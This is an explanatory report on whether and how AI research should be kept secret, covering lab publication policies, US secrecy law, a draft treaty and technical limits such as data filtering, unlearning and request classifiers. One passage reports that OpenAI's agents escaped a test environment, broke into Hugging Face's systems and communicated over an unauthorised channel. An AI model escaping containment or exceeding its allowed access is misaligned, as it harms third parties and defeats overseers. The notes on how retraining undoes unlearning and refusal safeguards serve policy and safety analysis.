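If an insight fits in one sentence, a paper may not be able to report it and still leave out the useful part. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla result, that parameters and training data should grow in about equal proportion, is useful to anyone who hears it. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) names it as the kind of finding that laboratories should consider keeping private. But such findings are also hard to keep private, because someone can reveal them in a single conversation.

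Authors can also delay publication until a date set in advance, until a defence is ready, or until another group is about to publish similar work. Delay deprives researchers of credit for their discoveries, which affects their careers, so the Partnership on AI suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of the finished paper. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can work back from the code to the text, but the authors can later show that they had the result first, because their paper produces the same code. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century when he published his law of springs as an anagram.

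Wasil and colleagues build a "responsive release" scheme on this idea. Researchers store a potentially dangerous paper in an encrypted archive with a time stamp and a note on why they withheld it. Once another team has published much the same finding, attackers would learn little new from the withheld paper, so the researchers publish it. They may also choose to publish it after a fixed period. But the scheme slows the spread of knowledge only until the first team outside it makes the discovery, and the two papers would probably split the citations. Somebody would also have to decide whether two findings were similar enough to justify release.

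Sharing with vetted readers lets other experts check the work and look for defences. The Grover team did this for several months, letting researchers obtain the largest version of its model by email. Vetting is difficult because anyone can claim to be a researcher, and those the authors turn away may accuse them of gatekeeping. Researchers also often don't know whom to tell. They can report a software flaw to the maker, who can fix it, but realistic fake video exploits human eyesight, which nobody is responsible for fixing. Licences and contracts can restrict what recipients do, though someone planning a crime is unlikely to respect them.

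### Review before publication

Authors may not be the best judges of their own work, because they want to publish it and rarely have training in risk assessment. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose that each major laboratory set up a review board with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. Reviewers would approve most papers after reading the abstract. They would have perhaps two weeks to review the rest and recommend publication, changes or secrecy. Authors would also fill in a questionnaire about misuse and the effect on competition between laboratories. OpenAI listed only 18 publications for 2022, and Wasil and colleagues expected three to ten decisions at a laboratory to need a full review.

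Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers, who would be employees, might fear retaliation for opposing a paper that their managers were keen to publish. Researchers might also treat the questionnaire as a formality. The Partnership on AI adds that reviewers tend to be cautious when in doubt, which could keep safe and useful research secret. It also says that small organisations lack the resources for elaborate procedures.

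Despite its subject, the Partnership on AI's white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) mostly calls for more disclosure. It recommends that researchers state what their contribution is, why they made it and how much computing they used, and that they discuss the consequences of their work openly. It also recommends that research leaders consider those consequences earlier and praise staff who identify problems, and that conferences make them part of peer review and set up a separate review for risky papers.

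Conferences have adopted the mildest of these ideas. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on broader impacts, and in 2021 it introduced a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, ethics and effects on society. Both came before the white paper, which treats them as early trials. They make authors think about misuse, but a statement about a risk does not remove the risky details from a paper. Researchers can also bypass a conference by posting their work online. Rules on reproducibility may push authors to release more. For example, the Partnership on AI describes a team whose paper is rejected because the conference requires public data.

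Some companies already reviewed papers internally before Wasil and colleagues made their proposals. DeepMind had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. Wasil and colleagues wanted such committees to consider catastrophic risks as well as more immediate ones. Outsiders can't easily tell how far laboratories have followed this advice, because a paper that a committee blocks usually leaves no public trace.

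### How the laboratories became more secretive

The clearest break with open publication came in March 2023, when OpenAI released its technical report on GPT-4. The report gave test results and discussed safety at length, but it omitted the model's size and architecture, its training data, the compute used and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for the omissions. Its GPT-3 paper three years earlier had included enough detail for Meta to copy most of the model's settings.

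Other leading laboratories took similar positions around that time. Wasil and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told *TIME* that the industry's culture of open publication might have to end. They also cite a post in which Anthropic said it rarely published capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, with more internal review and a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic. The newspaper's sources mainly linked the change to competition.

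Stanford HAI concludes in its annual survey of the field, *Research and Development* (2026), that "the most capable models are now the least transparent". It reports that developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without their training code and only four with fully open code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive models.

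A broader measure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives more mixed results. It scores developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose, and the five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading laboratories, rank in the middle. The scores in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) range from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The companies with the most capable models may thus disclose the least about how they trained them, while other companies disclose less overall.

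Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The index's makers changed its criteria in 2025 to require more from each disclosure, which may explain some of the fall.

The scores also show that a company can release a model's weights without explaining much about how it made the model. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26, although anyone can download many of their models. A malicious actor can use those models without knowing how they were made, while a researcher who wants to know what went into them may learn very little.

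### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

A laboratory that keeps a training method secret protects its lead over competitors and may also keep the method from malicious actors. Outsiders can't tell from the omission alone which purpose the laboratory had in mind. The Partnership on AI warned early on that a company might adopt an overly restrictive policy to protect its intellectual property while claiming to act responsibly.

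Commercial interests do not always favour secrecy, though. Wasil and colleagues point out that publishing can attract investors and talented researchers, so withholding results can also hurt a company. Anthropic says that it holds back capabilities research to avoid accelerating the field. This explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient, because the same policy keeps useful results from Anthropic's rivals.

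Fear of copying does not explain everything that AI companies withhold. Stanford HAI lists training data, compute and the effects of models on people after release among the major gaps in disclosure. Details of an architecture or a data mixture could help someone build a model, but information about a model's effects on people could not. Companies are more likely to withhold that information because of cost, embarrassment or legal risk. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

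The timing and audience of a release can also suggest why a company withheld research. A company concerned only about misuse could publish a method once an equally good one was public, as in responsive release, and could show the details to independent experts in the meantime. Whatever reasons it gave, a company that did neither would be acting as though competition mattered more.

### OpenAI's pre-training figures

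In one recent case, commercial and safety reasons conflicted. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November 2026 by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, revealed how well OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 had done in pre-training. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, leading laboratories usually guard such figures as trade secrets. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

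The figures are log-perplexities, or average loss per token, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, and 0.76 to about 2.1.

Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on a limit, based on this and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He expects new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the essay announced no agreement between companies and no rule in force.

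The measure has weaknesses, most of which Pachocki lists himself. Laboratories use different test data, so their numbers are hard to compare. A model that reasons at length before answering can be far more capable than its pre-training loss suggests. A laboratory could therefore comply with a limit on loss and still make a much stronger model through post-training.

The essay contains no training recipe, but competitors can still learn from it. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, the published graph shows little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, followed by a large improvement. If so, OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through post-training, and better pre-training has begun to improve its models again. A rival could use that to decide where to spend its research budget.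 Strong competitors gained similar knowledge when OpenAI announced o1 without explaining its method.

Disclosure of this kind would give almost nothing to a small group with eight chips. It mainly helps organisations that could already train large models, the same organisations that would have to take part in a common limit. Microsoft soon published a comparable figure of 0.819 for its own model, measured on OpenAI's test data with permission. Anthropic had not published one when Mowshowitz wrote. He thought securities law might be a reason, because the company had recently gone public.

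### What secrecy gains and costs

The main argument for secrecy is that it slows the spread of capability. Wasil and colleagues add that publication cannot be undone, whereas a laboratory that withholds a paper can always release it later. This favours waiting when the laboratory is uncertain. But waiting delays defenders as much as attackers and leaves mistakes in the paper uncorrected. The option to publish later is useful only if someone revisits the decision, so the Partnership on AI suggests setting a date to do so.

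Secrecy about methods seems to have slowed capable competitors only modestly since 2023. The leading laboratories have said little about their training for more than three years, yet the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, argues that the gap is small because AI progress comes mainly from better data. Competitors can obtain data by distilling a model through its public service, but not its settings and training tricks. He reasons that if those tricks were behind most of the progress, competitors would be further behind.

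His argument does not exclude other explanations. Competitors might have discovered the tricks themselves, hired people who knew them, or read about them in work by laboratories that still publish, as DeepSeek does. The gap might also have been smaller without secrecy. But all these explanations count against relying on voluntary secrecy to stop a well-equipped competitor, since it works only as long as every important laboratory takes part.

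Wasil and colleagues also hope that secrecy would give cautious laboratories a longer lead. If 20 laboratories were all within three months of the leader, each would feel pressure to neglect safety, whereas a few with a comfortable lead could take their time. Wasil and colleagues concede that this depends on the leaders being responsible, and that if they are not, concentrating power in a few firms could be undesirable. But secrecy can deprive outsiders of the information they need to judge whether the leaders are responsible.

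In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Exame, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part. The case is a good argument for outside scrutiny, but it doesn't show that laboratories should publish their training recipes, because METR could investigate without the public learning how OpenAI trains its models. Much of the oversight that critics of secrecy want could work this way.

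Reproducibility is harder to preserve. Stanford HAI says that missing code makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results, audit development and check safety claims. A few auditors with private access can check a particular claim, but they can't replace thousands of readers who may notice an error that nobody thought to look for. The Chinchilla study, for example, corrected OpenAI's advice on how to divide compute between bigger models and more data. DeepMind could make this correction because OpenAI had published the advice. The correction then made training more efficient for everyone, including malicious actors.

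Safety researchers can do some of their work without full details of how a model was trained. They can test whether it refuses dangerous requests if they have access to it, and study its internal calculations if they have its weights. But they need training details to learn why a behaviour arose, or whether the model had already seen the questions in a safety test. Wasil and colleagues would let researchers appeal for publication when the benefit to safety outweighs the risk. However, the appeal would go to people at the same company, and academics elsewhere would not know that there was research to request.

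Secrecy also adds to the advantage of the companies that already lead. In 2025 industry produced 87 of the notable models in Stanford's count and academia produced one. The cost of computing probably explains more of that difference than secrecy does, since a university that had the full method for a leading model still could not pay for the training. But published methods let university researchers study and criticise companies' models, even models they can't afford to build. Without those methods, governments and the public have to rely more on companies for expert advice about their own products.

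## Secrecy imposed by law or treaty

Authors and companies can choose to withhold research, but only a government can punish people for publishing it. Secrecy laws target writers rather than malicious readers, which is part of their appeal, because researchers usually sign their papers and have jobs to lose, while someone who downloads a paper is hard to find. The United States has restricted some scientific text in this way since the 1940s, and proposals for secrecy in AI research borrow heavily from US law.

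### Two American secrecy laws

Physicists were keeping nuclear secrets before any law required it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) traces the practice to Leo Szilard, who led an effort to withhold results that could help Germany build a bomb. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Withholding that result may have mattered a great deal, because nobody else had published it. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to tell him.

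The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear secrecy compulsory. Its 1954 version, which is still in force, covers "Restricted Data": all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and on using them to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists. Ordinary classification requires an official's decision and applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, whereas Restricted Data can include a calculation that a professor makes at home without government money or access to secrets. Anyone who discloses Restricted Data in order to injure the United States can go to prison for life. Someone who only has reason to believe that the disclosure will do so can get ten years. The government can also ask a court to block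 a disclosure in advance.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the applicant to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, and the office can renew it indefinitely. Applicants can claim compensation, but those who disobey may lose the right to a patent and face up to two years in prison. The Act does little to restrict AI papers, because the office has no application to review when a researcher posts a preprint and never applies for a patent.

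### A hydrogen bomb article written from public sources

In 1979 the freelance journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and relied on public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that three technical ideas in the article were Restricted Data wherever he had found them, and asked a federal court in Wisconsin to forbid publication. The judge agreed, because he thought the article might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think anyone could use it to build one at home.

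The ban held for about six months. During the case, a researcher on the magazine's side found reports with similar details on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, because officials had declassified them by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur who studied nuclear weapons, which set out much the same ideas. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. No higher court has ruled on whether the born-secret rule can bind private citizens. Mark and Scher call this the only case in which a court has directly addressed the question.

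The government could stop one magazine, but it could not keep other people from assembling the same public facts. By suing, it also confirmed that Morland had come close to the truth. Nuclear secrecy may still have helped, since no non-state group is known to have a nuclear weapon, but the difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium probably explains more of that than secrecy does. Getting enough chips is a similar physical obstacle for large AI training runs, but not for small experiments.

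### Encryption code on paper and on disk

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish the code and a paper describing it. US export law then treated encryption software as a munition, and putting it on the internet counted as exporting it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and they did not accept that he could publish the paper without one until after he sued.

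In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district court held in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. It found the licensing system to be an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a government restriction imposed before publication. Two of three appeal judges agreed in 1999. The full appeal court then decided to rehear the case, which cancelled their ruling, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 before the court could decide. The case therefore binds no other court, though it is often cited.

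Under the export rules of the 1990s, people could send a printed book of encryption code abroad but not the same code on a disk. Supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, printed its source code as a book, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into a computer. Controlling code but not text is effective only if it is difficult to turn the text into code. This is often still difficult for AI papers, but a rule that relied on the difficulty would weaken as AI agents got better at the task.

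### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually study in place of humans. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work.

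The board could only advise, and its plan depended on getting the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody had a system for doing this. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full. In March the board considered revised versions and voted to support publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by June.

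The Dutch government used a stronger power, telling Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to *Science*. It granted the licence in April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside two years later without deciding whether the requirement was valid. A country can therefore use export law to control a scientific paper even without a law like the Atomic Energy Act.

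Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the officials stepped in, and editors, reviewers and colleagues had the manuscripts. Officials who first see research when its authors want to publish can keep some details from the public, but they can't undo earlier disclosure of the result. This is one reason the most ambitious AI proposals cover experiments, funding and researchers as well as papers.

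### What US law allowed in late 2026

The main US export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover technology with both civilian and military uses, including technical information about controlled items. Sharing such information with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, called a "deemed export", and may need a licence. But the rules exempt most unclassified information once someone has published it, meaning made it available to the public without limits on passing it on. Publishing in a journal, at an open conference or on a website is enough. Research whose results scientists ordinarily publish is also exempt, provided they have accepted no secrecy conditions. An engineer may therefore break the law by privately explaining a controlled chip-making technique to a foreign colleague, though the colleague could freely read about it if the company had put it online.

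In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the weights of the most powerful AI models, exempting models whose weights were public. In May the Commerce Department said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

In late 2026, an American who had found a better way to train language models could legally publish it, unless the work involved classified information or was subject to government secrecy conditions or a contract with an employer that forbade publication. The Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act were still in force, but Congress had not passed a similar law for AI. The rest of this section describes proposed measures.

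### Whether Congress could classify AI research

Mark and Scher consider how a law for AI like the Atomic Energy Act would fare under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. They expect the amendment to cover training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. A research paper has an even stronger claim to protection than an algorithm, especially if it comes from a university. Courts might protect company research less.

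A ban on publishing such papers would be a prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. In the leading case, from 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a history of the Vietnam War, even though it was classified. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher conclude that even if the government labelled AI research as secret, it would still have to defend the restriction in court.

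Mark and Scher think the need for hard evidence would be the biggest obstacle to restraining publication. When the government sued *The Progressive*, everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. In September 2025, they saw no comparable demonstration for AI and no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative danger. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which gives the government a real incident to cite. But that break-in involved a finished model, and a training paper can do damage only after somebody has used it to build one, so the government would still have difficulty proving that the harm from publishing a paper is "immediate".

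A government would have a better chance in court of restricting the release of model weights, and perhaps training code, than of restricting papers. Courts accept some licensing systems if the standards are clear, decisions are quick, applicants can appeal to a judge and the government has to justify a refusal. They have also upheld restrictions on code because of what it does, such as helping people to make untraceable guns. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack.

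No agency could impose such a system on its own authority. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of major economic or political importance. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI companies, but the act is meant to secure supplies for defence, and Mark and Scher doubt that a president could use it to classify research.

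Even with a new law, the usual rulemaking process would be slow. A White House office can take up to 90 days to review a draft, the public normally gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. Together these steps can take eight months, not counting drafting, and DeepSeek needed only four months to match o1. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these steps. But outside researchers could use the comment period to point out that a rule covers harmless work, so skipping it would make mistakes more likely.

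Prosecuting people after they publish may reveal more of the secret at trial, so the government often prefers to discipline leakers quietly. That works with employees who have security clearances, but the government has no similar power over a student or a foreign company.

### Knowing which ideas to restrict

Caputo argued against controls on AI ideas seven months before Mark and Scher's analysis. He doubts that regulators would know which information to restrict, particularly if many companies were trying different approaches. They could require researchers to register every potential breakthrough, but that would burden the whole field for an uncertain benefit and give officials a power they could easily abuse. He also expects ideas to leak and outsiders to rebuild them from very little information, as DeepSeek did with R1. That case is weak evidence of what less capable groups could do.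 He would accept classification in "some extremely narrow and dangerous domains" but not as a main strategy.

The history of the transformer shows how hard it can be to recognise important research in time to classify it. The 2017 paper that introduced the design was mostly about machine translation, so an official reading it that year would have had little reason to make it secret. By the time its importance was obvious, thousands of engineers knew the design. Nuclear law avoids this difficulty by making a whole subject secret, so nobody has to recognise the important paper. An equally broad category for AI would cover much of computer science, including safety research.

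Caputo suggests that intellectual property law might help instead, for example through patent buyouts, in which a government buys the rights to an invention from its inventor. A buyout would reward researchers and let the government refuse law-abiding companies permission to use the invention. But patent offices normally publish the inventions they protect, so a criminal could read how the method worked and ignore the patent. To keep the method secret, the government would have to combine the buyout with something like a secrecy order.

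### A draft treaty that bans research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains the most developed proposal, a complete treaty text. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the researchers define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that they hope nearly every country would join. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

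Article VIII would also restrict research. It covers training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train, ways of training models outside monitored facilities, better AI chips, and better ways of making them. An international office would decide which of this work to allow under supervision and which to prohibit, and it could change the definitions later. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

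Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think limits on compute would fail without such restrictions. They use the estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After five years, training a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²¹. By their figures for chip speed, 16 unmonitored H100s could do that in three days. Governments would have to keep lowering their limits until they were monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if possible.

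Sudden jumps in efficiency are another concern. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so much less compute than today's methods that the limits become irrelevant.

The threefold rate may be too high here, because Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains from better algorithms appear only in large models. If so, the 16-chip threshold would last longer than this calculation implies. But better training data also helps small models, and people could keep starting from open weights. Limits on compute alone would therefore become less effective over time, even if the threshold lasted longer than five years.

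Article VIII would require governments to prevent prohibited research within their borders and forbid them to assist or share it, including by funding, teaching, supervising or publishing it. The list is long so that nobody can escape the ban by dividing a project between countries, for example by having a company in one country employ someone in a second to run chips in a third. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with publication and funding. Most researchers want a salary and a clean record, so many would leave a field that journals and funders had abandoned. Some might need help to leave. In 1994 several governments set up a centre to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, and the draft's commentary offers it as a model.

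Each country would set its own penalties, but Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Someone who made a forbidden discovery by accident would report it through a secure system.

The draft is least clear about small improvements. The article restricts methods that would "dramatically reduce" the compute needed, but the commentary says the ban must cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. A routing method that saved a third of the compute would probably be legal under the article but illegal under the commentary. Many such savings could add up if the ban were narrow, but a ban broad enough to prevent them would forbid a great deal of everyday engineering.

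The draft would stop new publications from the date of the agreement but would not try to withdraw earlier papers, so malicious readers would still have them. No government had adopted it by late 2026, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They hope countries will start with smaller steps, such as sharing information about their AI projects.

### How inspectors would check

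A government that joined such a treaty would want proof that its rivals were obeying the research ban. Scher lists 28 ways to get that proof. Some are familiar police and intelligence methods, while others depend on technology that nobody has fully developed. Scher leaves open exactly which research would be illegal.

| What inspectors would watch | Number of methods | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
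| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, searches | Small projects leave few physical traces |
| Organisations known to do similar work | 12 | Resident auditors, automatic checks of code, review before publication | Secret organisations escape them |
| Known chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods | Hidden chips escape them |
| The spread of knowledge and capable models | 3 | Better security for algorithms and data | They delay a project but can't show that it has stopped |

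Organisations and researchers whose legal work is close to the banned kind would have to send their results to inspectors for review before publication. The inspectors might use software to sort most of the results quickly. Researchers who now develop their code in public would have to stop doing so. Scher would also have these organisations and researchers submit their plans before starting work, which might avoid what happened with the flu papers, when officials stepped in after the result was known. But he concedes that it is hard to predict what research will lead to, which is very close to Caputo's objection. The reviews would mainly prevent honest mistakes, but they would also make it harder for people who broke the rules to claim that they had misunderstood them.

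Inspectors could also search published research, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does for signs of undeclared nuclear work. This would find researchers who openly defied an AI ban, perhaps because they opposed it on principle, but not projects that published nothing. By the time inspectors noticed a forbidden paper, other people would already have copies.

Scher proposes that laboratories improve security around the methods they still keep private. Rival states may have stolen some already, but he points out that those states would have their own reasons to keep the methods from spreading further. He expects better security only to delay the spread, because such insights are often too small to secure.

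Hidden experiments are an even harder problem. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than the equivalent of eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that size. He would rely partly on researchers' need to test their ideas in larger models. The largest data centres would be supervised, and inspectors could check the code of each training run there for methods unknown before the ban. A secret team might still discover something, but it would have trouble using it at a scale that mattered. This approach is more promising than trying to find every small experiment, but it would not cover a large data centre that inspectors had missed.

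Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate assumes that humans still do the research, because the risk of losing a career would not deter a copied AI model. Scher therefore includes measures to prevent the development and spread of AI systems that can do the research, such as a limit on the amount of code in their training data.

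These powers would let governments know where AI researchers worked, read what they wrote on their work computers, question them and search their property. Scher warns that officials could use the same methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. In the draft treaty, he and his colleagues still argue that superintelligence would be a greater danger to freedom, because it could give a handful of people control over everyone else. That argument depends on superintelligence being a real prospect soon. A government worried mainly about fraud or ordinary cybercrime would gain much less from the same powers.

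## Limits on what AI models know and answer about building AI

Instead of keeping papers secret, companies and governments could limit AI models' ability to explain them or turn them into code. Researchers could then keep publishing and reading one another's work, and the limits would mostly affect people who can't use a paper without a model's help.

A developer can remove a topic from the training text, erase the model's knowledge of it after training, train the model to refuse certain requests, or check each request as it arrives. Checking requests works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. An open-weight model has only the limits built into its weights, and users can change those weights.

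### Filtering the training text

Data filtering removes chosen topics from a model's training text so that the model never learns them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether this could keep knowledge about biological weapons out of open-weight models. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, some on the full text and others on a filtered version. They used a list of technical terms to find documents that might be dangerous, then a small language model trained to classify those documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

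The filtered models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about biological threats, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the models further on biological text to try to restore the missing knowledge. The models largely resisted this through 10,000 updates and 300 million tokens, which is unusually good for a safeguard on open weights. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few dozen updates. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training text, so the test gives little evidence about how the filtering would hold up against an opponent with the money to train for much longer.

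The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool would. This matters even more for AI research than for biology, because an agent that implements a paper starts by opening it. Even an unfiltered model has to look up recent work. Claude Fable 5.1 was released in September 2026, but its training text ends in June, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so it can use an August paper only by reading it. Filtering therefore can't keep a model that searches the web from using the newest insights.

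The filtering method would also work for AI research. A classifier could probably recognise papers on training language models at least as easily as papers on dangerous viruses, and at a similar cost. A model trained without the papers on language models would be less useful to someone working offline. In Prime Intellect's contest, for example, agents without internet access drew on published ideas they had learned in training.

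The finding that other abilities did not suffer is much less likely to carry over. Few people need detailed knowledge of biological weapons, and a model can explain cell division without it. But the code that trains a language model consists of loops, arrays and calculus, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips resembles the software for weather forecasting or any other large calculation. Filtering out all of this would make the model a much worse programmer, while filtering out only the papers would leave it able to program, understand the mathematics and follow a paper in its prompt.

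Knowledge about building AI would also be easier to restore to a model than knowledge of dangerous biology. The AI literature is large and mostly free to download, while text on the most dangerous biology is scarce and partly secret.

### A cap on code

Scher suggests a cruder limit for a world that has agreed to stop advancing AI. Code could make up at most 5% of a model's training tokens, which is meant to prevent the development of models that can do AI research. Inspectors would only have to measure the share of code, without judging which papers or programs were dangerous.

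A 5% share can still be a lot of code. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 5% of that is 740 billion, more than twice as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on. A cap on the share also allows more code as the total grows, so a developer that doubled the amount of ordinary text could double the code too. A fixed maximum number of code tokens would be stricter, but somebody would have to work out how much code a model needs before it can do AI research.

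The cap would also need a rule on whether the solutions that models write during post-training on programming problems count as training tokens. If they don't, a model could become a strong programmer from a small amount of human code. If they do, the inspectors would need records of the whole post-training process as well as the original text.

Ordinary users would lose a lot, because programming is one of the main things people use these models for. Scher's proposal makes sense only to someone who already accepts the treaty's premise that superintelligence is near and extremely dangerous. No company would adopt it alone, since its customers would move to a competitor whose model could program.

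### Erasing knowledge and training refusals

Barnett and Scher suggested unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed one well-known method alongside *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. Their method continues the training with a new loss:

loss = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

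Here h is the list of numbers that represents a piece of text at one layer of the model, and h₀ is the same list before unlearning. The first term pushes the representation of text to forget, x_f, towards a meaningless random direction u, scaled by c. The second penalises any change in the representation of text to retain, x_r. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

On a small open-weight model, the method reduced accuracy on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point, but the model also lost introductory knowledge of virology and computer security that the researchers had not meant to remove. Unlearning AI research would probably cause more such damage, because the text to forget and the text to retain would be so similar. Unlearning also tends to hide knowledge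 more than it destroys it, so a few dozen training updates could usually undo such methods before O'Brien and colleagues tried filtering.

Developers train a model to refuse requests during post-training, by showing it examples of requests it should decline or rewarding it for declining them. Anthropic keeps versions of its models without this training to test what they are capable of. Refusal training doesn't remove the model's knowledge or ability, so the limit lasts only until someone retrains the model.

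Refusal works best when the request itself shows harmful intent, as a request for help poisoning a reservoir does. But a request to speed up a training program looks the same whether it comes from a criminal, a student or a safety researcher. A model that refused all such requests would obstruct much AI safety research, which often involves training models to see how they go wrong. Anthropic evidently worries about this, because its safety tests for new models have included one for refusal to help with such research.

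### Checking each request

A company that runs its own model can add a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers for certain topics. If the classifier flags a request, the service can block it or pass it to a weaker fallback model. Unlike filtering, a classifier doesn't make the main model less capable, and the company can correct the classifier's mistakes without retraining the main model.

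Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers work in two stages. A probe, which is a small detector that takes little compute, examines the main model's internal calculations during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a language model trained to recognise misuse. The results from the probe and the language model together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained the language model on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers generated.

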